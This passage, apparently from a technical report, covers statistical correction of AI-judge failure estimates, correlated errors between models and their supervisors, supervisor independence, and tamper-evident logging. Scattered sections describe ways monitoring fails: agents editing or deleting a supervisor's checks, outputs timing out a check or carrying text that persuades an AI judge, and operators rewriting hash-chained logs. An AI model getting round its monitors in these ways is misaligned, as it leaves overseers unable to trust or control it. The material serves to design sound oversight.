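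Lee and colleagues also calculate how many labels an interval of a given width requires. In their main example, the supervisor catches 70% of failures, has a specificity of 90% and flags 70% of items. About 200 labelled examples give an interval less than ten points wide. However, the corrected failure rate in this example is exactly 100%, so they cut off the part of the interval above 100%. If the same supervisor flagged 50% of items, their variance formula implies that an interval of that width would require about 880 labels, split equally between failures and acceptable items.

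An unequal division is often better. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about

((1 − p)/p) × √((1 − t)/(1 − s))

acceptable items for every failure. For the supervisor with a 5% flag rate, this is about ten to one. With 600 labels, it gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 for an equal division. The rule reduces the 880 labels in the other example to about 745.

The operator does not know the supervisor's error rates in advance, so the method begins with a pilot of perhaps ten items of each kind. Such a small pilot gives a poor estimate of a good supervisor's error rates. If the specificity is 97%, there is a 74% chance that ten acceptable items will produce no false flags.

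### Combining expert labels with the supervisor's verdicts

An operator who can have experts label a random sample of live items may not need the correction, because the share of failures in that sample is already an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

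Their analysis suggests that the correction will seldom outperform expert labels alone when failures are rare. In the first example, the supervisor's specificity would have to be above about 98.4%, rather than 97%, for the correction to do so.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses expert labels on a sample to correct the supervisor's flag rate on all live items. Each verdict counts as 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable item. PPI subtracts the supervisor's verdict from the expert's for each item in the sample, then adds the average difference to the flag rate. Suppose experts label 1,000 random live items and find 24 failures, while the supervisor flags 52 of the same items. The average difference is (24 − 52) / 1,000, or −2.8 percentage points. If the supervisor flags 5.0% of all live items, the PPI estimate is 5.0% − 2.8% = 2.2%.

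A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' 2.4% and adjusts it for the difference between the supervisor's two flag rates, 5.0% on all items and 5.2% in the sample. The weight on this adjustment depends on how well the supervisor's verdicts predict the experts'. If the supervisor caught 22 of the 24 failures, the weight is about 0.42 and the estimate is 2.3%. If its verdicts were useless for predicting the experts', the weight would be near zero and the estimate would stay close to 2.4%.

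The table compares the methods for the first example, where the true failure rate is 2.3% and experts label a random 1,000 of the 100,000 live items. The margins come from the published variance formulas.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected flag rate | ±0.14, but centred on 5.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.25 |
| PPI | ±1.10 |
| Expert labels alone | ±0.93 |
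| PPI++ | ±0.75 |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin and is the only one centred on the wrong value. Ordinary PPI is less precise than the expert labels alone because this supervisor's false flags add more noise than its verdicts remove. PPI++ is as precise as an estimate from about 1,550 expert labels without a supervisor.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples whenever the supervisor is imperfect. It also shows that for yes-or-no verdicts, a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. Both results assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the same data.

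They then tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using two language models as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. PPI++ produced 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. The Rogan–Gladen correction produced intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are nearly useless for estimating a quantity between 0% and 100%.

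### When the labelled items differ from live traffic

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because the share of failures in a calibration set often differs from the share in live traffic. Suppose half the items in a calibration set are planted failures. The supervisor with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would flag 46.5% of that set, 3.5 percentage points less than the true 50%. PPI would add those 3.5 points to the live flag rate of 5%, giving an estimated failure rate of 8.5% when the true rate is 2.3%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 2.3%, because the mix of the calibration set does not affect sensitivity or specificity.

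Lee and colleagues simulated a live failure rate of 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, including PPI, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who leave such differences between the two rates for future research. But the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the supervisor's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set as on live traffic.

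Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when that assumption fails. If an operator measures a supervisor's error rates on one system and applies them to another, the estimated failure rate for the second system is too high by about

(b × Δs − (1 − b) × Δt) / J

where Δs and Δt are the second system's sensitivity and specificity minus those in the calibration set, and J comes from the calibration set. With a failure rate of 2.3%, a specificity one point lower than expected adds 1.1 points to the estimate if J is 0.87, and 3.3 points if J is 0.3. Labelling more items from the first system would not remove this bias. It would only make the interval around the wrong answer narrower.

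Fiedler tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answering multiple-choice questions. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. On biology, Gemma answered 23.4% of the test questions wrongly and Qwen 28.2%. Fiedler then measured one judge's error rates on Qwen's answers alone and used them to correct the results for both models. Gemma was better by 4.8 points, but it appeared worse by about 13 points before the correction and by 33 points after it (95% interval 19 to 49).

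The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring its error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points worse than Qwen to 53 points better. PPI++ with labels from both models put Gemma 15 points ahead. The direction was right, but the interval of 6 to 24 points still excluded the true difference.

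PPI++ does not solve the problem if the operator reuses labels from another system. Fiedler shows that the weight must then be 1/J to allow for different failure rates, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ had an advantage in his tests because labels were available for each model.

He recommends checking whether J differs between systems before sharing a calibration set, but finding no clear difference does not guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. Yet the shared correction still made Gemma appear 6 to 9 points worse, with intervals that excluded zero, when the models were almost exactly equal.

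*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a supervisor's error rates can change with the mix of agent runs, even if it treats every system alike. Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of failures in short runs and 40% in long ones. Its sensitivity is 65% on a calibration set where half the failures occur in long runs, but 50% in live traffic where long runs account for 80% of failures. A majority vote of three independent verdicts would widen this gap from 15 points to about 19, because it raises sensitivity to 97% on short runs and lowers it to 35% on long runs. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the estimates for short and long outputs separately and then combining them. This works if each group has enough labels and the operator has grouped the outputs by the feature that affects the supervisor's error rates.

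The supervisor's error rates may also change when the deployed system is updated, even if users' requests stay the same, because the new version may answer in a style that the supervisor judges differently. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) therefore tests the calibration on labelled outputs from the new system. If the average error differs from zero, it recommends recalibrating or making no claim about the system's absolute performance.

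A fresh random sample from each deployed system, combined with PPI++, is the safest choice when experts can label enough items. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the only labels come from planted failures or another set with an artificial proportion of failures, but it needs a strong supervisor and evidence that the supervisor's error rates apply to live traffic. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their task, counts violations that mechanical checks can confirm and uses a judge for the rest. With suitable caution, it presents the corrected rates only as a check on its main results.

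### A correction in use: AI reviewers of scientific papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a paper, human or AI, made the same criticism. The study covered 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. There were about 65,000 pairs of criticisms to compare, too many for people to label, so GPT-5.4 judged whether the criticisms in each pair were similar. The calculation is the same as for a failure rate, except that the positive case is a similar pair instead of a failure.

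The researchers tested the judge on 164 labelled pairs. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. The corrected rate is therefore (p − 0.032) / 0.840, where p is the share of pairs the judge labels similar.

| Reviewers compared | Judged similar | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
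| Human and AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the rate for two humans but barely changes the rate for two AI models, because their false matches and missed matches almost cancel out. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the papers and the judge's error rates, so the intervals reflect uncertainty about both.

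Similar pairs made up 43% of the calibration set, far more than among the reviews. Ordinary PPI would have raised the rate for two humans from 6.0% to about 9.7%, so the Rogan–Gladen correction was a sensible choice. But the specificity estimate is based on only three errors. The corrected rate for two humans would be 4.6% with two errors and 2.1% with four.

The calibration set also contained no pairs of criticisms by two humans. Kim, Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume the judge's error rates would be the same for such pairs. An assumption of this kind failed in Fiedler's biology test. Two AI models make the same criticism an estimated 3.5 times as often as two humans before correction, and about six times as often after it. The study gives good evidence that AI reviewers make the same criticisms more often than human reviewers do, but the factor of six depends on only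 three labelled errors.

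## How independent must a supervisor be?

Two AI reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism several times as often as two human reviewers do. If AI models also overlook the same things, an AI supervisor may approve the very outputs that the deployed system gets wrong. The usual remedy is to make the supervisor independent, but the word covers several properties, and a supervisor can have one without the others:

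- Model: the supervisor runs on a model with different training data, from a different developer and model family.
- Evidence: it can check the facts for itself and does not depend on the deployed system's account of them.
- Operation: the deployed system cannot alter it, cut off its input or switch it off.
- Organisation: someone other than the team behind the deployed system pays for it, appoints the people who run it and hears its findings.

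A company that rents its chatbot from one supplier and its AI supervisor from another can fairly claim that the two models are independent. But the supervisor has very little independent evidence if it reads only the chatbot's summary of each case, and very little organisational independence if the chatbot's product manager decides which flags the board sees.

### A precedent in engineering

Engineers who check safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models existed. The current edition of their main standard, IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2025), covers systems, software and hardware. The standard separates three forms of independence. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own view of the problem. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to examine and can report without the developers' approval.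 Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget.

A Malaysian government guide based on the 2012 edition, JDN's *Section 2.3 Guiding Principles of IV&V*, requires all three "both in reality and perceptions". The budget matters because, as the National Academies warn, tight deadlines and limited money can push managers to cut independent checking, even when large software changes call for more of it.

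Technical independence corresponds roughly to independence of model and evidence, and the other two forms to independence of organisation. None of the three closely matches independence of operation, presumably because flight software cannot interfere with the engineer who inspects it. An AI agent with access to a company's servers, however, may well be able to interfere with its supervisor.

### What shared errors cost

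Suppose a deployed system fails on 5% of items and its supervisor misjudges 10% of items. If b is the failure rate, q is the share of items the supervisor misjudges and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of error, both go wrong on a share of items equal to

bq + ρ√(b(1 − b)q(1 − q))

With no correlation, the supervisor misses a tenth of the failures, or 0.5% of all items. With a correlation of 0.5, it misses about three-quarters of them, or 3.8% of all items. The table shows the results for 10,000 items, of which 500 are failures.

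| Correlation | Failures missed | Sensitivity | Acceptable items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90% | 950 |
| 0.1 | 115 | 77% | 885 |
| 0.3 | 246 | 51% | 754 |
| 0.5 | 377 | 25% | 623 |

The supervisor's accuracy is 90% in every row, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would see no change. The number of flags falls from 1,400 in the first row to 746 in the last, which an operator could easily take as a sign that the deployed system had improved.

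The same correlation reduces sensitivity more when failures are rarer. If the deployed system fails on 1% of items, a correlation of 0.1 lowers sensitivity to 60%, compared with 77% in the table.

Shared errors are another reason why error rates measured on a different system's failures may not transfer to this one. Suppose the true failure rate is 5%, the operator measured a sensitivity and specificity of 90% on failures written by staff, and the correlation on live traffic is 0.5. The supervisor would flag 7.5% of live items, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would then give an estimated failure rate of −3.2%.

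### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming relies on separate teams making different mistakes. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports new experiments now that language models make extra versions easy to produce.

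Knight and Leveson published the classic test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more, comparing its output with a trusted reference program's.

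Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than the total suggests. One Virginia program was right on 99.8% of tests, but it failed on 94 of the 97 tests that one Irvine program failed. A supervisor that relied on the Virginia program for the right answers could have had an accuracy of 99.8% and a sensitivity of about 3% when checking the Irvine program. Comparing the two programs' answers directly would have exposed a failure on any of the 94 tests where their wrong answers differed. The correlation between their failures was only about 0.2, but when failures are this rare, that is enough to make the check nearly worthless.

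About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Drawing programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

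Knight and Leveson concluded only that a calculation which assumes independence can greatly overstate reliability, not that extra versions are useless. Their experiment covered one small application, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Advocates of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misstating what the study did.

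Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that life-critical software must fail so rarely that experiments cannot establish whether different versions of it fail independently. Operators of AI supervisors can often test for independence, because many of the failures they look for are common enough to collect. Two supervisors that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 5.5% if the misses had a correlation of 0.5. An operator can find out which figure is closer by running both supervisors on the same known failures. But the number of known failures needed rises quickly as the claimed miss rate falls. Three independent supervisors of this kind would together miss 0.1%, and showing that directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 known failures, none of them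 missed by all three.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Two studies from 2025 measured shared errors across many language models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

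Using models from different companies helped only modestly. With other measured features held constant, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about two percentage points on Helm and about seven on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. The regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 60% for two average models.

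Two models can also be connected even though their names don't suggest it. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 of the Helm questions, or about 22%, and gave different answers on only about four of those. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An operator who paired them would have gained almost no independence.

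Shared training is only one possible reason for the agreement. Models may also choose the same wrong option because it is plausible enough to mislead anyone, including people. The cause matters little to an operator, because a supervisor that makes the same mistake as the system it checks will miss the failure either way. Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious objection. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models. It could explain some of the link between accuracy and shared error.

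The study also shows that when one model marks another's answers using its own judgment, it accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and rejects a right answer if it would have got the question wrong. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, and underrates more accurate ones. For this reason, a supervisor much weaker than the deployed system will raise many false flags, even if it was trained very differently.

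*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on judging more directly. Its similarity measure works like Cohen's kappa, except that the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Without this adjustment, any two accurate models would look similar just because both are usually right. The measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it can detect near-agreement.

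Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. That figure is inflated because better models earn higher marks and also tend to resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still substantial, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

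Earlier work found that AI judges favour their own writing, a bias known as self-preference, so many evaluators chose a different model as judge. Goel and colleagues show that this is not enough to avoid bias. A supervisor may also favour a model that was trained on the supervisor's output, even if the two are sold under different brands. Researchers call this preference leakage.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of questions and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They compared each model only with models from other developers, to exclude pairs in which one descends from the other, but this would not exclude models trained on a rival developer's output. The models date from early 2025 or before, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation they found does not establish a cause. The newer comparison of AI and human reviewers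 is consistent with this finding, but it measured shared criticisms rather than shared errors.

The most accurate supervisor may also be the one most likely to share the deployed system's mistakes, so an operator may have to choose between accuracy and independence. Suppose again that the system fails on 5% of items. A supervisor that misjudges 10% of items, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the system's, catches 64% of the failures. One that misjudges 15%, with a correlation of 0.05, catches 77%, but it wrongly flags 15% of acceptable items instead of 9%. Operators can't tell from a leaderboard which is better for a given deployment. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pairing of model and judge, using items with known answers. For a supervisor, this means testing on failures that the deployed system has produced.

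### Five models checking one

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, built by a group at Stanford, for a program that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The monitor uses differences between models. Five other models with different architectures, each trained on the same task, read the same scan as the main program, and the share that agree with it becomes a confidence level. The radiologist sees this level as green, yellow or red, and low confidence is a prompt to look again. The monitor doesn't need access to the main program's internals, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product whose maker doesn't disclose how it works.

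The team tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 scans. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that, when the main program reported a bleed, the monitor raised accuracy by up to 38.57% and gave false alarms (warnings about correct results) in fewer than 1% of cases. These figures held for settings where 5% to 30% of patients have a bleed. The gain in practice depends on radiologists correcting the errors the monitor points out, which they won't always do.

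The results were weaker when the main program reported no bleed. Where 5% of patients had a bleed, 98% of these negative results were already correct. A monitor that wrongly doubted one correct result in 20 would give about five false alarms per 100 negative results and find at most two errors. Fang and colleagues found that at low rates of disease, the false alarms for negative results often outweighed the benefit. The balance was best where 30% of patients had a bleed, a rate typical of emergency departments.

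Performance improved as the number of models rose from one to five, with four or five working best. But the monitor's errors were usually on scans that radiologists also find hard, such as those with a very faint bleed or a feature that closely resembles one. Knight and Leveson suspected the same pattern in their programs. Performance also varied with patients' sex, age and race, which the Stanford team attributes to gaps in the training data or differences between the training and test populations. Adding models with new architectures would not fill a gap in training data that all the models share.

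### Facts of its own

The five Stanford models all read the same image. If the bleed does not show up on it, they can all agree and be wrong. Only different evidence, such as a second scan or the patient's later diagnosis, would reveal the mistake.

Access to independent evidence may compensate for a supervisor sharing a model with the system it checks. The Mayo Clinic's supervisor shared a model with its chatbot, which should be close to the worst case. Yet the published counts imply a correlation of only about 0.08 between the chatbot's failures and the supervisor's errors, perhaps because the supervisor could consult the clinic's guidance instead of relying on its training. The Parkinson's supervisor used a different model from the system it checked and still missed serious drug errors. The two studies differ too much for a clean comparison, and the Mayo figures cannot show whether a different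 model would have done better. But the results are evidence against making a change of model the first priority.

When the system being supervised is an agent, the supervisor's independence depends largely on whether it can see the state of the world or only the agent's record of it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that runs a repository's tests and interprets the results itself. The tests are useful evidence, but the agent and the check share an environment. Protected tests, a separate security scan or a reviewer who reads the actual changes would add new evidence. With a browser agent, a page may be out of date or contain hostile text, so a checker that looks only at the final screen can be misled along with the agent. The checker may need to query the underlying system directly.

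If an agent that grants refunds writes that a customer's parcel arrived damaged, a supervisor that reads only the conversation can check whether the policy covers damaged parcels. It cannot tell whether the customer reported damage by another route, or whether the company has already refunded the order. A lookup in the order database can easily show whether the order was refunded, and the result does not depend on which model runs the lookup. Shi and DiFranzo caution that separate evidence can also be irrelevant. A test that a program passes is independent of the model that wrote the program, but it does not show whether anyone had authorised the change.

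### Out of the deployed system's reach

A supervisor is useless, however good its judgement, if the deployed system can turn it off. Older engineering systems offer some guidance. Knight and Leveson describe the flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran on separate microprocessors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a delay, and backup procedures let the crew land safely. On part of Sweden's railways, signals turned red when two control programs disagreed. In both cases disagreement led to a safe state, and neither program could overrule the other.

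Similarly, an AI agent's risky action would wait until the supervisor approved it, and stay blocked if the supervisor crashed or failed to reply. If actions proceed by default, an agent can escape supervision by accident, for instance by producing so much text that the check times out. The halt after a red verdict in *DxDirector* is closer to the safer pattern.

The agent's permissions matter just as much. A coding agent that can edit every file in a repository can also edit the supervisor's rules if they are stored there. It might do this without intending harm, for example by deleting a check that keeps failing because it mistakes the check for a bug. The supervisor therefore needs its own credentials, and settings that the agent cannot change. It also needs a feed of the agent's actions from a source the agent does not control, so that the agent cannot choose which actions the supervisor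 sees. Protecting the supervisor's past records from editing is a separate problem.

Isolation can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. An operator can test a supervisor's defences by giving a human tester the same permissions as the agent and asking them to stop the supervisor, cut off what it needs to work, or mislead it.

Operators cannot close every channel between a deployed system and its supervisor, because the supervisor has to read the system's output. That output can contain text that persuades a language-model judge to approve it, whether the system composed the text or copied it from a hostile web page. Supervisors built on the same model may respond to the same persuasion. Fixed rules and database lookups are useful here because persuasive wording does not affect them.

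### Who pays and who listens

Banks faced the question of organisational independence when they came to rely on statistical models for lending and risk. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, in which they asked banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. The regulators said validators should generally be people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in its approval.

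Influence is the easiest of these to overlook. An outside firm may run a supervisor with complete freedom but send its findings to a mailbox that nobody with authority reads. Incentives can do damage less visibly. If the team running the supervisor earns a bonus for releasing the product on time, it has a reason to raise the flagging threshold shortly before the release, which would make the product look safer to outsiders.

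AI developers publish little about how they separate checking from building. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They looked for signs that the checker either was separate from the part of the system that acts or used meaningfully different evidence. Running the same model a second time did not automatically count.

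| What the document shows | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Independence of the checker | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |

Many of the documents mentioned critics, judges or guardrails without explaining what separated them from the agent. Shi and DiFranzo want developers to state who or what does the checking, what evidence the checker receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's, and what happens when a check fails.

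The counts do not show how many deployed agents lack an independent check. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, one person did the main coding, and research papers need not describe a company's internal controls. But a customer or regulator with only public documents could seldom tell whether a supervisor is independent.

### The case for the developer's own supervisor

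Developers have good reasons to run supervisors themselves. The first-stage checks that use the least compute need access to the deployed model's internals. A check that must approve an action before it runs has to run close to the system, because every call to an outside company adds delay and another point of failure. Developers also hear of new kinds of failure first and know which odd behaviour is normal. Sending every conversation to an outside supervisor would expose customers' private data to one more organisation.

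Access and speed are strong reasons for the developer to run the program that makes each decision, but much weaker reasons for the developer to grade it. An outside tester can plant failures, choose which unflagged items experts will read and calculate the error rates without slowing any action. SR 11-7 allowed a similar split in banking. Developers and users could do some validation work where they were best placed to, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically.

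People who know a system well because they built it can still miss its faults. NASA reports that issues in the Space Shuttle and International Space Station programmes surfaced well into operations, despite the work of its best engineers, and that new tools and perspectives uncovered problems with potentially severe consequences. The claim is based on the experience of NASA's own independent checking programme, which has an interest in showing its worth. But it fits what Knight and Leveson saw. Their most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with the other programs.

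Fang and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring suppliers of medical AI to support monitoring as a condition of deployment, with an independent body, such as the American College of Radiology, overseeing it through accreditation. They favour an outside body partly because suppliers are reluctant to reveal how their models work. Fang and colleagues' own monitor lets a hospital run some checks without those details, but each new clinical use needs its own labelled data.

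Outside supervisors still usually depend on the developer for records. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked from transcripts that OpenAI provided. A reviewer in that position should draw the sample directly from the live system, or compare the developer's records with a source the developer does not control, such as a cloud provider's network logs or the customer's account history.

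## How can a supervisor's records be made tamper-evident?

An outside reviewer usually works from records that the operator has held for months and could have edited. A tamper-evident record lets a reader detect later changes and deletions, though it may not prevent them. No cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries on a machine they control, as Schneier and Kelsey note in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Preventing deletion requires storage that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

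### What a record should contain

Someone reading the records later needs to establish what the supervisor saw, which version of it judged the item, what it decided and when, and what happened next. The table shows an invented entry for the customer-service agent that must not grant refunds outside company policy.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 48,213 |
| Item and source | Conversation C-7719, messages 1 to 14, copied at the company's network gateway |
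| Hash of the input | 7d03…b8, covering everything in the supervisor's prompt |
| Location of the input | Encrypted store, item 7719-a |
| Supervisor version | RS-14, with a hash of its full configuration |
| Rule | Refund policy, version 7, section 3 |
| Verdict | Flag; score 0.83, threshold 0.60 |
| Times | Captured 10:02:11, judged 10:02:13 UTC, 4 September 2026 |
| Immediate effect | Refund held for review |
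| Hash of the previous entry | c15e…4a |

The record should include all of the supervisor's input, not just the conversation. If the supervisor looked up the order in a database, the record should include the result, because an out-of-date result could explain a wrong verdict. Without a record of the ten rules in the *DxDirector* supervisor's prompt, a reviewer can't tell whether the supervisor misapplied a rule or never received it.

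A reviewer may not confirm the flag until the afternoon. That decision should go in a new entry that refers back to number 48,213, because nobody should edit the original. The log also needs entries for items the supervisor passed and for checks that crashed or timed out. Without entries for passed items, nobody could later draw a random sample of them to look for misses. A chatbot that gives a million answers a day would add about half a gigabyte of log entries a day at 500 bytes each, not counting the conversations.

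### Chaining the entries together

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, or hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a whole library. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. In a toy version with three-digit fingerprints, each entry contains a risk score from the supervisor. Its fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of that score and 7 times the previous fingerprint. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint. The last column shows the fingerprints after somebody changes the third score from 91 to 19 to make a flagged conversation look harmless.

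| Entry | Score | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 012 | 012 |
| 2 | 8 | 092 | 092 |
| 3 | 91, changed to 19 | 735 | 663 |
| 4 | 15 | 160 | 656 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 | 622 |

A verifier who recalculates the fingerprint for entry 3 gets 663, but the log contains 735. If the editor replaces the 735 with 663, the mismatch moves to entry 4, where the verifier gets 656 but the log contains 160. To hide the change, the editor must rewrite every fingerprint from entry 3 onwards, which changes the last one from 150 to 622.

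The toy arithmetic is easy to cheat. If scores could be any number, someone could change the fourth score to 519 and the entry's fingerprint would still be 160, so entry 5 would not need to change. Finding such a substitute is not feasible with SHA-256.

### When the operator rewrites the chain

An operator who runs a hash-chained log can change an entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on in moments. The new chain is consistent, so it passes the check. The operator can also delete entries from the end, because what remains is still a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes. To detect both kinds of tampering, the system lets a verifier supply the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

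Using a secret key to compute the hashes in a chain of records helps protect it against attackers other than the operator. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain against five kinds of tampering, with 100 trials of each, and the check detected all 500. This is good evidence that the software works as designed, but the test assumed the attacker didn't have the key, which an operator normally would.

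Schneier and Kelsey considered an attacker who takes over the logging machine and everything stored on it. In their scheme, the machine shares its first key with a trusted computer elsewhere. After writing each entry, it replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. A hash can't be reversed, so an attacker who arrives after entry 500 gets the key for entry 501 but cannot forge the first 500. The trusted computer can recalculate every key from the first and check the whole log.

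From entry 501 onwards, the attacker can write anything. In a message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey said that such logs work only if the machine can be trusted when it writes them. A dishonest operator could keep a copy of the first key. To guard against this, someone other than the operator has to hold evidence of what the log contained.

The operator signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The operator can still rewrite the records and sign the new chain. But if an auditor has kept a signed hash of 150 and the operator later presents a signed hash of 622 for the same five entries, the two signatures prove that the operator vouched for two different histories.

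A trusted timestamping service outside the operator's control receives a hash of the records, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the records themselves. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds such a timestamp to its sealed records of agent runs. This prevents the operator from writing a log in December and claiming that it dates from September. But an operator could have two versions of the September log timestamped, one accurate and one flattering, and decide later which to show.

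The operator can commit itself to a single version of the log by sending every new hash and entry count to an auditor, customer or regulator. Hourly copies of a 32-byte hash take up only about 280 kilobytes a year. The operator could still rewrite anything logged since the last copy, which is up to an hour's entries if copies are hourly.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) anchors selected records of AI agents on a blockchain, but acknowledges that other append-only services could do the same job. It also notes that readers must still trust the operator if the log is kept within the operator's own domain. A company with one auditor could get much of the benefit by emailing the auditor the latest hash each day, provided the auditor keeps the emails and compares them with the log.

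### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A verifier checking one entry against the latest hash in a chain has to process every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their prototype needed three kilobytes. It uses a Merkle tree, in which the log hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry, and the operator signs it.

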